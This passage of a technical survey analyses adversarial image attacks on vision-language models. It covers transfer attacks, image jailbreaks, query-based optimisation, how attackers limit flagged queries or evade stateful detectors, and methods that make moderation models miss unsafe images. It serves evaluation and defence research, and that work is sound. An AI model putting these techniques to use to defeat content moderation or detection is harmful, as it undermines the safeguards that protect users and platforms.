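Yunqing Zhao and colleagues introduced this kind of attack on VLMs in 2023 with AttackVLM, which used CLIP and a related model, BLIP, as surrogates. According to Li and colleagues, AttackVLM's lasting finding was that matching the altered image to a target image works better than matching it to a target text. Later that year, Dong and colleagues' attack on Bard succeeded 22 per cent of the time.

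Li and colleagues then examined why such attacks failed on newer commercial models. The perturbations were spread almost evenly over the image and had little recognisable structure. Many of the victims' replies were vague, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". Vague replies made up 6 to 76 per cent of failures, depending on the attack and the victim. The models often detected something odd in the image but did not recognise the target.

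M-Attack changes one thing in the objective. At every step it crops a random part of the altered image, enlarges the crop to full size and matches it to the target, or to a crop of the target. Each region then has to carry some of the target's content by itself. With three CLIP encoders as surrogates, M-Attack has reported success rates above 90 per cent on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

### Why averaging over crops steadies the gradient

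M-Attack-V2, the successor by Zhao and colleagues, starts from a defect in this procedure. The gradients from two successive crops are almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity near zero, even when the crops share most of their pixels. This happens because the surrogate encoders divide their input into a fixed grid of patches, so moving the crop by a few pixels slightly changes the contents of every patch and almost completely changes the pattern of pixel gradients. M-Attack also crops the target image at random, so the optimisation target changes at every step.

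The remedy on the image side is to average the gradients of $K$ crops before each update. Write the gradient from crop $k$ as $g_k = \mu + \xi_k$, where $\mu$ is the average over all possible crops and $\xi_k$ is what is peculiar to this one. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single gradient and $\bar\rho$ the average correlation between the peculiar parts of two crops, then

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k\Big) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2 .$$

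Ten uncorrelated crops reduce the variance to 0.1 of its original value. With $\bar\rho = 0.2$, ten crops reduce it only to 0.28, and adding more cannot reduce it below 0.2.

Zhao and colleagues use ten crops and report that the similarity between successive gradients rises from near zero to about 0.2. These figures fit the model, in which two gradients, each averaged over $K$ independent crops, have a similarity of roughly $\|\mu\|^2 / (\|\mu\|^2 + \sigma^2/K)$. A value of 0.2 at $K = 10$ implies that $\sigma^2$ is 40 times $\|\mu\|^2$, so a single crop would give a similarity of 1/41, or about 0.02. The fit is only approximate because M-Attack-V2 also reduces variation in the target by cropping the target image only slightly and adding a few similar pictures as further targets.

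Lower variance can't fully explain the better transfer, though. Using the entire image at every step eliminates crop variance, yet that variant transferred worst for Li and colleagues. Cropping changes the objective to one that is harder to satisfy by exploiting a surrogate's quirks, and averaging then reduces the noise in optimising it.

### What M-Attack-V2 achieves

The October 2026 version of the paper tests the attack on six commercial models. The attack may change each pixel value by at most 16 of the 255 brightness steps, twice the common limit of 8. The main tests use 100 pairs of source and target images from a 2017 competition. GPT-6.1 Sol scores how well the victim's description matches the target, and a score above 0.3 counts as a success. A second test uses 1,000 pairs on five of the models. The table gives success rates in per cent.

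| Victim | M-Attack, 100 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 100 pairs | M-Attack, 1,000 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40 | 61 | 26 | 52 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40 | 60 | 28 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24 | 76 | 32 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85 | 97 | – | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 95 | 98 | 87 | 97 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88 | 95 | 72 | 88 |

The new attack's success rates are lower on the larger sample, but the results still support the claim of progress. On GPT-6 Astra, it beats M-Attack by 25 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2. The absolute success rates from 100 pairs are less reliable. For what appear to be the same settings, different tables in the paper report 76, 72 and 58 per cent for GPT-6 Luna. The corresponding figures for GPT-6 Astra are 60, 69 and 68 per cent.

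Success rates are lower on a stricter test, which requires the victim's description to match all the keywords that people chose for the target image. This happened for 16 per cent of pairs on GPT-6.1 Sol, 20 per cent on GPT-6 Astra and 48 per cent on Claude Sonnet 5.5. When matching a quarter of the keywords was enough, the rate was about 70 per cent on the two GPT-6 models. But AttackVLM, which hardly ever succeeds on these models, also reaches 13 to 15 per cent on that lenient test, so roughly that share of matches is probably due to chance.

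The success rate depends heavily on $\varepsilon$. On GPT-6 Astra it was 13 per cent at 4 brightness steps, 44 per cent at 8 and 68 per cent at 16, while on Grok 4.7 it was 57 per cent at 4. In a test by Zhao and colleagues, people picked out 42 per cent of the altered images at 16 steps and 27 per cent at 8, so the changes are not always imperceptible at the setting used for the headline figures.

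The ablations, which remove one component at a time, start from 68 per cent on GPT-6 Astra and 58 per cent on GPT-6 Luna. Without crop averaging, the rates fell to 57 and 44 per cent. Without both crop averaging and the additional targets, they fell to 49 and 32 per cent, still somewhat above M-Attack. Part of the gain must therefore come from elsewhere, most likely the surrogates, since M-Attack-V2 uses four CLIP encoders and M-Attack uses three. Adding two surrogates from outside the CLIP family raised the main result on GPT-6 Astra from 60 to 73 per cent, a larger gain than crop averaging gave. This fits the idea that varied surrogates isolate what models share.

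M-Attack-V2 had succeeded against GPT-5 on 96 to 100 per cent of images at every level of reasoning effort. The GPT-6 models may be far more robust, but part of the drop could come from a stricter judge, because GPT-4o judged the older replies and GPT-6.1 Sol the newer ones.

### More from the same surrogates

In September 2026, Nie and colleagues presented O-Attack, which uses three CLIP encoders like M-Attack but gets more out of them. It matches several late layers instead of only the last. It also pulls the image towards captions of the target and away from captions of the original. During optimisation it randomly switches off parts of the surrogates, so that the perturbation can't depend on any one of them. If $r$ is the similarity to the target for one surrogate and one crop, the image part of its loss is

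$$-\,\mathrm{mean}(r) + \lambda_v\,\mathrm{var}(r),$$

with mean and variance taken over all surrogates and crops. The second term penalises a perturbation that works very well on one surrogate and poorly on another, which a plain average would accept.

On 1,000 pairs at $\varepsilon = 16/255$, O-Attack succeeded on 77.1 per cent of images on average across ten commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. M-Attack-V2 reached 65.5 per cent and M-Attack 36.2. These rates aren't comparable with those in the table above, because the victims differ and the judge's threshold is 0.5 instead of 0.3. On six of the models, O-Attack's average fell from 81.4 to 71.2 per cent without the random switching and to 64.2 per cent without the captions.

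The images also worked when the prompt was a question the attacker had not seen. Average accuracy on a set of visual questions fell from 60.7 to 16.1 per cent. This test is easier for the attacker, since any wrong answer lowers the score.

Comparisons between transfer attacks need care even when two papers state the same $\varepsilon$. Zhang and colleagues define $\varepsilon$ as the average limit per pixel and allot more of this budget to the regions that a caption describes. Suppose half the budget is spread evenly and the other half goes to a fifth of the image. Pixels in that fifth may then change by up to $3\varepsilon$ and all others by up to $0.5\varepsilon$. This permits changes that $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$ forbids, so a higher success rate may partly reflect the different constraint.

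### Where transfer fails

Transfer weakens quickly when the surrogate and victim come from different model families. In *MAA*, Zhang, Bai and Huang (2025) altered images, within a limit of 4/255, and one word of the accompanying text so that models would no longer match pictures with their captions. With one CLIP encoder as the surrogate, the attack succeeded in 99.5 per cent of cases on that encoder and 54.4 per cent on a larger CLIP. The rates were 31.8 per cent on ALBEF and 41.1 per cent on TCL, which differ from CLIP in design and training. An older method that changed only the text already succeeded in 9 to 10 per cent of cases on those two models.

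The captioning test changes only the image and uses BLIP as the victim. BLIP's score on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, fell from 131.4 to 107.5 with CLIP as the surrogate and to 84.0 with ALBEF, so the captions kept much of their quality. The small perturbation budget partly explains the attack's weakness, since M-Attack-V2 also achieves little on the GPT-6 models at 4/255. As in the later work, cropping helped the attack, whose success on the larger CLIP fell from 54.4 to 25.5 per cent without it.

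The strongest evidence against transfer comes from attacks with a different goal, making a model comply with harmful requests that its safety training should make it refuse. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) used more than 40 open VLMs and optimised each image on one model or on eight at once. The images always worked on the models used to build them, including on requests held back from the optimisation, but had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or language model.

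Schaeffer and colleagues found that attacks transferred only between closely related models. When the victim and surrogate started from identical parameters and the victim was trained on some additional data, a judge's score for harmful compliance rose from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with about 87.5 per cent on the surrogate itself. Images built using eight models closely related to the victim transferred almost fully, except when the victim's training had an extra stage. They stress that they do not claim transfer attacks are impossible.

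### Does the goal explain the difference?

To make the victim describe a dog as a market, an attack only has to make it recognise a market in the image, and every model that can name scenes needs some representation of markets. A jailbreak has to change how the language model responds to a request that stays the same. No ordinary photograph means "comply with this request", so there is no obvious target image, and the optimisation may settle on a pattern that affects only one model.

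Safety training is a poor explanation for the lack of transfer, because Schaeffer and colleagues also found no transfer for models whose language model had never been safety-trained. They cite an attempt by Bailey and colleagues that used two surrogates and had goals other than jailbreaking, and it did not transfer either.

The two groups of experiments differ in more than their goal. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised the probability of whole replies through the complete model, while M-Attack and its successors matched image embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues' images had to work for many requests, whereas each M-Attack image only had to depict one target. The victims also differed. None of these papers includes an experiment that could settle the matter by keeping surrogates, victims and $\varepsilon$ fixed and pursuing both goals with both objectives.

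On present evidence, the attacks that transfer best have goals that a picture can express, including some that matter for safety. Nie and colleagues asked models to decide whether images contained unsafe content such as violence. Their perturbation cut the share of unsafe images detected from 76.3 to 9.1 per cent for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7 to 1.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. The models explained their verdicts by describing harmless scenes. They were still applying their rules but had misread the images. An evaluator who finds that jailbreak images don't transfer to a product therefore can't conclude that its image moderation is robust.

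### A victim in the constraint

Some papers describe an attack as free of victim feedback and then write a formula that requires it. Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Robustness Evaluation Framework for Vision-Language Models*, train a surrogate that turns an image and a question into one vector, close to the vector of the correct answer $a$. The attack then changes image and question to push the two apart. With $\hat{E}$ for the surrogate, $\hat{E}_a$ for the answer encoder and $t'$ for the changed question, their problem is

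$$\min_{\delta,\, t'} \; \cos\big(\hat{E}(x+\delta, t'),\, \hat{E}_a(a)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta, t') \ne f(x,t).$$

The constraint contains the victim $f$, so an attacker can check whether it holds only by sending $f$ the altered input and reading the reply. An attack that did this would be query-based. Yet Ramesh Babu and colleagues present the absence of such feedback as an advantage of their method.

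Their algorithm supports the claim better than the formula does. It takes the victim as an input but never calls it, and it keeps whichever perturbation gives the lowest similarity on the surrogate. The results also suggest that the attack does not enforce the constraint. If it did, every image it returned would succeed by definition, but the reported success rates on visual questions are 94.3 per cent against ViLT, 91.0 against BLIP and 80.4 against GIT. The constraint is the test for success, so it belongs in the goal entry of the threat model.

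The success test is weak because the attack may reword the question, and only a penalty discourages it from changing the meaning. Calling the attack "zero-query" also leaves out what the attacker knows. The attack uses the correct answer, and its surrogate has the same design as ViLT, the victim on which it succeeds most often.

### Queries to build, to select and to score

The same paper also uses the victims' replies to select its 1,000 test questions, keeping only those that every victim answered correctly without an attack. This filter is legitimate, but the experimenters had to query every victim to apply it. Whether a query counts against the attacker depends on how the experimenter uses the reply.

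| Purpose of the query | What the reply decides | Does it count in the attacker's budget? |
|---|---|---|
| Build | The next change to this image | Yes |
| Select | Surrogates, settings, or which of several finished images to use | Yes, if the replies come from the victim under test |
| Score | The reported success rate, including which clean inputs qualify | No |

M-Attack-V2 builds each image without querying the victim, but its surrogate models were chosen using victim queries. Zhao and colleagues compared four pairs of surrogates and six sets of four on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5, which would take 3,000 queries if they used 100 images for each combination of surrogates and victim. Against Claude 3.7, the best pair succeeded on 70 per cent of images and the other three on 5 to 16 per cent, so an attacker without these results could easily have picked a pair that rarely succeeds.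 The choice mattered less among the sets of four, and the set that Zhao and colleagues chose was not the most successful on Claude 3.7.

The choice of surrogates relied on older models, so it is closer to a fair zero-query test for the GPT-6 models, although the developers are the same and new models may inherit components from old ones. The step size is a clearer problem because the paper justifies its value by the success rates on Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, two of the models in the main results. For these two victims, "zero-query" describes only how the attack builds an image, though the practical effect is small because the attack works about equally well at every step size tested.

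Researchers can also use more than a victim's replies when choosing an attack. Nie and colleagues got the idea of matching late layers from examining the internals of LLaVA-v1.6 and InternVL-3.5, and both models are among their 14 additional victims. Their results on proprietary models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6, whose internals they could not inspect, are better evidence for the zero-query claim.

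## Improving one image with the victim's feedback

An attacker who may query the victim while building the image can measure whether each change helps. Let $F(\delta)$ be the loss that the attacker computes from the feedback on $x+\delta$, such as the margin between two answer probabilities. A query gives the value of $F$ at one point, but the attacker has no formula to differentiate. With a limit of $N$ queries, the problem is

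$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} F(\delta) \quad \text{using at most } N \text{ evaluations of } F .$$

Each new perturbation may depend on everything the attacker has seen so far:

$$\delta_{n+1} = A\big(\delta_1, F(\delta_1), \dots, \delta_n, F(\delta_n)\big).$$

The rule $A$ is usually an algorithm that a researcher wrote by hand, though it can also be a trained policy.

### A gradient from two queries

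Many of these algorithms estimate the gradient $g$ of $F$ and then proceed like a white-box attack. Take a random direction $u$ and a small step $h$. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, then

$$F(\delta \pm hu) = F(\delta) \pm h\,(u \cdot g) + \tfrac{h^2}{2}\, u^\top H u + O(h^3).$$

Subtracting the two versions removes both $F(\delta)$ and the curvature term:

$$\frac{F(\delta+hu) - F(\delta-hu)}{2h} = u \cdot g + O(h^2).$$

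Two queries therefore show how fast the loss changes along $u$. If the components of $u$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of $(u \cdot g)\,u$ over all directions is $g$. The attacker can thus estimate the gradient from $q$ directions as

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{F(\delta+hu_i) - F(\delta-hu_i)}{2h}\, u_i .$$

This takes $2q$ queries. Comparing each $F(\delta+hu_i)$ with the same $F(\delta)$ takes only $q+1$ queries, but the curvature term no longer cancels. *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior* (Cheng, Miao and colleagues, 2024) calls this version random gradient-free (RGF).

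A smaller $h$ reduces the error from curvature. But if the victim samples its replies, a smaller $h$ also makes the estimate noisier, because the attacker divides a random difference by a smaller number.

### Why the number of pixels matters

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has $d = 150{,}528$ values. Random directions in so many dimensions are almost perpendicular to one another, so $\hat g$ is roughly the part of $g$ that lies in the space spanned by the $q$ directions. That part has on average a share $q/d$ of the squared length of $g$. The expected alignment between estimate and gradient, measured by the cosine, is therefore about

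$$\sqrt{q/d} = \sqrt{100/150{,}528} \approx 0.026$$

for 100 directions. An alignment of 0.5 would take about 37,600 directions.

As long as the loss is nearly linear, a step along this estimate lowers it 2.6 per cent as much as a step of equal Euclidean length along the true gradient. Matching one true gradient step would take 39 such steps and about 3,900 one-sided queries. The image would also move about six times as far from its starting point as with one true gradient step, which matters when $\varepsilon$ is small.

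An attacker can get more from each query by searching fewer dimensions. Suppose the attacker varies only a coarse 32 × 32 colour grid, which has 3,072 values, and enlarges it to full size. Within this smaller space, 100 directions give an alignment of 0.18. The alignment with the full gradient is 0.18 times the share of the gradient's length that lies in the space. For a random space of this size, that share would be one seventh, which would cancel the advantage. The method therefore assumes that smooth changes affect the victim more than arbitrary ones do, as did the attack on medical VLMs.

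The assumption held for the image classifiers that Cheng and colleagues attacked with up to 1,000 queries per image. Reducing the dimension raised RGF's success rate from 54.5 to 73.6 per cent on Inception-v3 and from 44.2 to 55.8 per cent on a vision transformer.

A surrogate can also suggest a direction. If its gradient has alignment $a$ with the victim's, that direction is worth about $a^2 d$ random ones. Even a poor surrogate with $a = 0.1$ would replace 1,505 random directions. The attacker has to assume that the surrogate and victim respond alike, and can't check $a$ without querying the victim. Suya and colleagues call such attacks hybrid and add two more uses for a surrogate. It can supply the starting image, or the attacker can retrain it on the victim's answers.

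### ZO-SPSA: one direction at a time

*Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (Guan, Jin and Wang, 2026) applies the two-point estimate to three open VLMs with a method called ZO-SPSA. The method draws one random direction $\Delta$ per step, and its formula divides by each component of $\Delta$ instead of multiplying by it. The two operations give the same result when the components are $+1$ or $-1$. The main experiments use Gaussian components, and division produces very large values when a component is close to zero. These values don't affect the attack, because it keeps only the sign of each component of the estimate, and dividing by a number gives the same sign as multiplying by it.

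Keeping only the signs also means that, at each step, the attack chooses between a random pattern of increases and decreases and its opposite, so two evaluations of the loss provide one bit of information. Guan and colleagues describe the estimate as dimension-free, which is true of the number of evaluations it needs but not of its accuracy. In a 224 × 224 image, the typical alignment of one such step with the gradient is about 0.0026. They also report that the loss keeps fluctuating within a band instead of falling steadily, as one would expect from steps this poorly aligned.

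Their threat model allows only input-output interactions, but the objective requires more than most services return. The attack minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p(y_i \mid x_{\text{adv}}, t),$$

where $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are fixed replies that the attacker has chosen. This is the cross-entropy of several target replies, which a text-only service does not reveal and a service that returns log-probabilities normally reveals only in part.

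The probes' pixel changes would also be lost in an ordinary image upload. With $h = 0.0001$, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, they are typically about a fortieth of one brightness step in an 8-bit image. Saving the two probes as 8-bit files would round them to the same picture, so the measured difference would be zero. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker who can feed unrounded pixels to the model and read all its token probabilities doesn't need backpropagation, but it doesn't show that customers of a hosted VLM could run the attack.

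Guan and colleagues compare the costs with those of a white-box attack on the same models.

| Victim | White-box memory | ZO-SPSA memory | White-box time | ZO-SPSA time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 32 GB | 16 GB | 9 hours | 55 hours |
| LLaVA | 62 GB | 30 GB | 6 hours | 48 hours |
| InstructBLIP | 38 GB | 29 GB | 3 hours | 22 hours |

(The paper's text gives 5 hours for ZO-SPSA on MiniGPT-4, but 55 hours fits its remark that the method is much slower.) The lower memory use helps only someone who runs the victim on their own hardware, and that person could usually compute the gradients too with a larger graphics card.

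The query count is also ambiguous. Guan and colleagues give the budget as 50,000 forward passes in one place and 50,000 iterations in another, and each iteration evaluates the loss twice. They use a batch size of 8. If the budget is 50,000 iterations and each evaluation scores eight target replies, the total is 800,000 replies scored.

### P-BO: a surrogate's loss as the first guess

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model of $F$, a Gaussian process, to the queries so far, instead of estimating a gradient at one point. The model gives each candidate image a predicted value $\mu$, where higher is better for the attacker, and an uncertainty $\sigma$. The attacker next queries the image with the highest $\mu + \beta\sigma$, so the search favours images with a high predicted value or high uncertainty.

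P-BO, the method of Cheng and colleagues, starts this model from the loss $F'$ of a surrogate instead of from zero. After each query it corrects the prediction by the observed difference between $F$ and $\lambda F'$, where the weight $\lambda$ sets how much the surrogate influences the prediction. Their bound on the search error is proportional to the distance between the victim's loss function and the surrogate's, so using a poor surrogate can make the attack less successful than using none. On Inception-v3, for example, ordinary Bayesian optimisation succeeded on 89.2 per cent of images, P-BO with $\lambda$ fixed at 1 on only 60.8 per cent, and P-BO with $\lambda$ fitted to the observed losses on 91.4 per cent.

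Cheng and colleagues then attacked three VLMs, with MiniGPT-4 as the surrogate. They took 120 captioned photographs, allowed 1,000 queries per image and set $\varepsilon = 16/255$. The prompt asked for a caption, and the attack succeeded if the caption contained neither a chosen word for the main object nor a close synonym. P-BO with a fitted $\lambda$ succeeded on 95.8 per cent of images against InstructBLIP, 90.8 per cent against mPLUG-Owl and 96.7 per cent against VPGTrans. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation reached 68.3, 79.2 and 45.8 per cent against the same three models, in that order.

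Successful attacks on InstructBLIP took a median of 11 queries. The first ten are random images used to start the method's model, so at least half of the successes came no later than the first query that P-BO chose. These successes must be due mostly to the surrogate. *B-AVIBench* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2024) lists the components of these models, and MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP have the same type of vision encoder, the same kind of connecting module and the same language model, Vicuna. mPLUG-Owl has a different encoder and language model, and P-BO needed about twice as many queries there, 27 on average against 13. An evaluation with an unrelated surrogate would better test how much the method itself contributes.

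P-BO also needs scores. Its feedback is a log-likelihood that relates the chosen word to the victim's caption, and a text-only service would not return this log-likelihood.

### Attacks that see only success or failure

If the attacker learns only whether an image succeeds, most small steps leave the answer unchanged, so the two-point difference is usually zero. Decision-based attacks therefore return to the minimum-norm problem. They start from an image that already succeeds, usually because the change is very large, and then shrink the change while keeping the attack successful.

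The answers are informative only near the boundary between success and failure. The attacker can find a point $x_b$ on it by a binary search between the clean image and the successful one. Random steps from $x_b$ then land on either side. If $s_i$ is $+1$ when step $i$ leads to a success and $-1$ when it doesn't, the estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\, u_i ,$$

as Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, write it up to notation. This estimate points towards the successful side. The attacker moves along it and then searches back towards the clean image for a closer boundary point. Other attacks, including the original Boundary Attack, try random paths and keep the ones that help.

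For *B-AVIBench*, Zhang and colleagues adapted three decision-based attacks to VLMs and tested them on 14 open models, using only the models' text replies. An attack succeeds when the benchmark's score for the reply falls to zero. Each attack may send up to 1,500 queries. It uses up to 100 of them to add increasing amounts of Gaussian noise until the attack succeeds, and the rest to reduce the change to the image. The average success rate was 50 per cent, ranging from 14 per cent for OpenFlamingo-V2 to 91 per cent for MiniGPT-4.

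All three attacks have identical success rates because they share the noise stage. The other 1,400 queries affect only the size of the change. On visual perception tasks, the average Euclidean distance was 24.6 with an attack called PAR, 10.9 when the Boundary Attack followed it and 2.1 when SurFree followed it. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest distance is about twice the maximum that a budget of 8/255 per value permits at this resolution, and the smallest is about a sixth of that maximum. The success rate is calculated without a limit on $\delta$, so it measures how many images fail under some amount of noise and isn't comparable with a rate at a fixed $\varepsilon$.

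The attack probably contributed little to some of the successes. For MiniGPT-4 on visual perception, the success rate was 100 per cent and the average distance after SurFree was 0.00, so the model's replies scored zero on practically unaltered images. The model may have failed on many of these images before the attack, and random sampling would also help an attacker who has 100 tries.

### Successes only, or all attempts

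Let $T$ be the number of queries an attack needs for an image, infinite if it never succeeds. With a limit of $N$ queries, papers often report the success rate $\Pr[T \le N]$ and the average

$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid T \le N],$$

which leaves out every failure. An attack that solves only the easiest images and wastes its whole budget on the rest can have an excellent average. The queries that the attacker actually sends are $\mathbb{E}[\min(T,N)]$ per image, and dividing this by the success rate gives the queries per success.

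The published results against mPLUG-Owl show how much this matters. The last two columns of the table are based on the assumption that every failed attack used all 1,000 queries. P-RGF is RGF with a surrogate's gradient added.

| Attack | Success rate | Queries, successes only | Queries, all attempts | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGF | 46.7% | 312 | 679 | 1,455 |
| P-RGF | 34.2% | 274 | 752 | 2,201 |
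| Bayesian optimisation | 79.2% | 58 | 254 | 321 |
| P-BO, $\lambda = 1$ | 83.3% | 24 | 187 | 224 |
| P-BO, fitted $\lambda$ | 90.8% | 27 | 116 | 128 |

For RGF, 56 of 120 attacks succeeded, so the average over all attempts is $(56 \times 312 + 64 \times 1{,}000)/120 \approx 679$. P-RGF averages fewer queries than RGF over successful attacks but more over all attempts, and it succeeds less often. The ranking of the two versions of P-BO reverses in the same way. Even the best attack in the table uses more than four times its published average number of queries per image.

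The average number of queries over all attempts depends on the limit $N$, because failed attempts use more queries when $N$ is higher. Plotting the success rate at every number of queries up to $N$ avoids this problem. If a paper gives only averages, readers can still compare two attacks fairly on the images that both solved.

An evaluator should also specify what counts as one query, since scoring an image on eight prompts takes eight queries. If the finished image works for many prompts, the attacker only has to make it once, so the number of queries per use may be small even if making the image took many.

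### Money and time

Queries to a hosted model cost money, and the service may limit their rate. Based on the costs Hu and colleagues give for their smaller preprocessing measurement, each query costs 0.125 to 0.625 cents, so 1,000 queries would cost about 1 to 6 dollars. The 100,000 loss evaluations that ZO-SPSA's iterations imply would cost at least 125 to 625 dollars and, at one per second, take 28 hours.

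A query limit does not cover the attacker's own computing. P-BO, for example, must refit its statistical model and search the surrogate for the next image before each query. Suya and colleagues argue that evaluations should account for local running time, since an attacker wants the most successes in the time available. They also describe how queries become practically unlimited when the model runs on the attacker's own device, inside protected hardware that hides its parameters.

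### Queries that cost more than others

Some replies can get the attacker's account suspended. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, consider classifiers that detect forbidden content. A query is flagged if the classifier puts it in a forbidden class, whatever the image really shows. With a cost $c_0$ for every query and an additional cost $c_{\text{flagged}}$ for a flagged one, the attacker pays

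$$C = Q_{\text{total}}\, c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\, c_{\text{flagged}} .$$

Ordinary decision-based attacks do badly by this measure because they work at the decision boundary, and about half of their queries land on the wrong side of it. Debenedetti and colleagues tested them on an ImageNet classifier, treating the original class as the forbidden one. HopSkipJump made a median of 1,752 queries to reach a Euclidean distance of 10, and 953 of them were flagged. For the Boundary Attack, 84 per cent of queries were flagged.

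An attacker can reduce the number of flagged queries by searching for the boundary more cautiously. If there are 10,000 positions between a successful image and the original, a binary search jumps to the middle, where it has an even chance of triggering a flag. A line search starts at the successful image and moves one position at a time until the first flag. A two-stage search takes 100 coarse steps and then up to 100 fine ones.

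| Search | Flagged queries | Total queries |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | About 7 | About 14 |
| Two-stage line search | 2 | Up to 200 |
| Line search | 1 | Up to 10,000 |

At these upper limits, the two-stage search becomes preferable to binary search when $c_{\text{flagged}}$ exceeds about 37 times $c_0$. The full line search is worthwhile only when $c_{\text{flagged}}$ exceeds 9,800 times $c_0$.

Debenedetti and colleagues also attacked a commercial image detector. To reach a median change of 32 brightness steps, which people can see, the cautious version of an attack called RayS needed 79 flagged queries and the original needed 172. The team recommends reporting total and flagged queries separately, so that readers can decide how much weight to give each.

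Salmani and colleagues object that this approach gives almost no weight to unflagged queries. On the social network X, their example, an account may post 2,400 times a day and faces suspension after 5 to 10 violations. A cautious version of HopSkipJump can make a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. With a limit of 10 violations, the 100 flagged queries would use up 10 accounts. The million unflagged queries would use up about 400 if the attacker opened a new account whenever one reached its daily limit. Salmani and colleagues instead divide the remaining search interval according to the relative weight of flagged and unflagged queries. When a flagged query counts as much as 1,000 unflagged ones, the weighted query total for binary search is about 2.5 times the total for their method.

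Even the reduced query counts may be too high, since *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender.

All these victims are classifiers, and a flagged query is one on which the attack has failed. With a VLM, failed queries and flagged queries can differ. An attacker who wants a dog described as a market may send thousands of failed images without triggering any content filter. An attacker who sends a forbidden request with every image may trigger the filter each time, however the image changes. An evaluation of a VLM therefore needs separate counts of failed and flagged queries.

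### Detecting a sequence of queries

A defender can also look for attacks that never trigger a content filter, because the queries of one attack resemble each other. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes such a defence as a classifier with a feature extractor $H$, a store of past queries and a threshold $\tau$. The defence reports query $x_n$ if

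$$\min_{i<n} \; \mathrm{dist}\big(H(x_n), H(x_i)\big) \le \tau .$$

How well a detector works depends partly on how it stores past queries. An early one by Chen, Carlini and Wagner reset after each detection. According to *Blacklight* (2020), it therefore caught only a small proportion of an attack's queries, and a persistent attacker with several accounts could continue. Blacklight compares short fingerprints of each image with those of all past queries, regardless of account, and has cut the success rate of some attacks to zero.

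*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) points out two weaknesses in comparing pairs of queries. Harmless queries can be similar by chance, and an adaptive attacker can adjust the step size to stay just above the threshold $\tau$. Lowering $\tau$ helps this attacker, while raising it produces more false alarms.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) adds a second check. Its system first collects similar queries, then tests whether the classifier's probabilities for them are correlated over time, as they should be when each query depends on the answers to earlier ones. It detected all attack sequences in the main test, with false alarms on at most 6 per cent of harmless ones. The comparable figures for earlier detectors were 97 and 42 per cent. It also withstood an adaptive attack designed to evade similarity checks.

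A false-alarm rate of 6 per cent is still high for a large service. If one user in a thousand is an attacker, the system would report about 60 innocent users for each real attacker. The second check assumes that the outputs for ordinary similar images, such as frames from a surveillance camera, are independent over time. That seems doubtful when the same car stays in view for a minute.

Lee and colleagues tested classifiers, so their rates may not carry over to VLMs. Driving systems and computer agents send long series of nearly identical images in normal use, so similarity is a weaker sign of an attack there. The number of queries also matters. HopSkipJump leaves hundreds of similar images in the store, a typical successful P-BO attack on InstructBLIP leaves 11, and a transfer attack leaves one. To measure a detector's effect, an evaluator can run the attack with the detector on, end each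 attempt at the first alarm, and report the success rate and the alarms on normal traffic.

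## Casting the attack as a sequential decision process

The query-based attacks described so far treat every image as a new problem and carry nothing over from one image to the next. An attacker who expects to alter thousands of images could instead train a policy, a network that chooses the next change to an image from what the attacker has seen so far. Researchers usually set up this training as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts:

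$$(S, A, P, R, \gamma).$$

$S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R$ is the reward for that step. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, so a policy can choose actions from the current state without a record of earlier steps. An episode is one run from a starting state to the end. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma \le 1$ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight when it is below 1.

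*Adversarial Agents* (Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) specifies such an attack more fully than most. The victim models are image classifiers, not VLMs. They sort small photographs (CIFAR-10) or pictures of house numbers (SVHN) into ten classes and return a probability for each.

### State, action, transition and reward

The state contains the current image $x_t$, its true label $y$ and the victim's scores for the image:

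$$s_t = (x_t,\, y,\, Z(x_t)).$$

An action picks $N = 5$ of the image's 3,072 values and changes each by at most 0.05, or about 13 brightness steps. In the first of two versions, RL Max Loss, the attack then pulls the result back to within a Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$ of the original image $x_0$, which gives a candidate $x'_t$. It sends the candidate to the victim and keeps it only if the true label has become less probable. With $f(x,y) = \log Z(x)_y$ for the log-probability of the true label,

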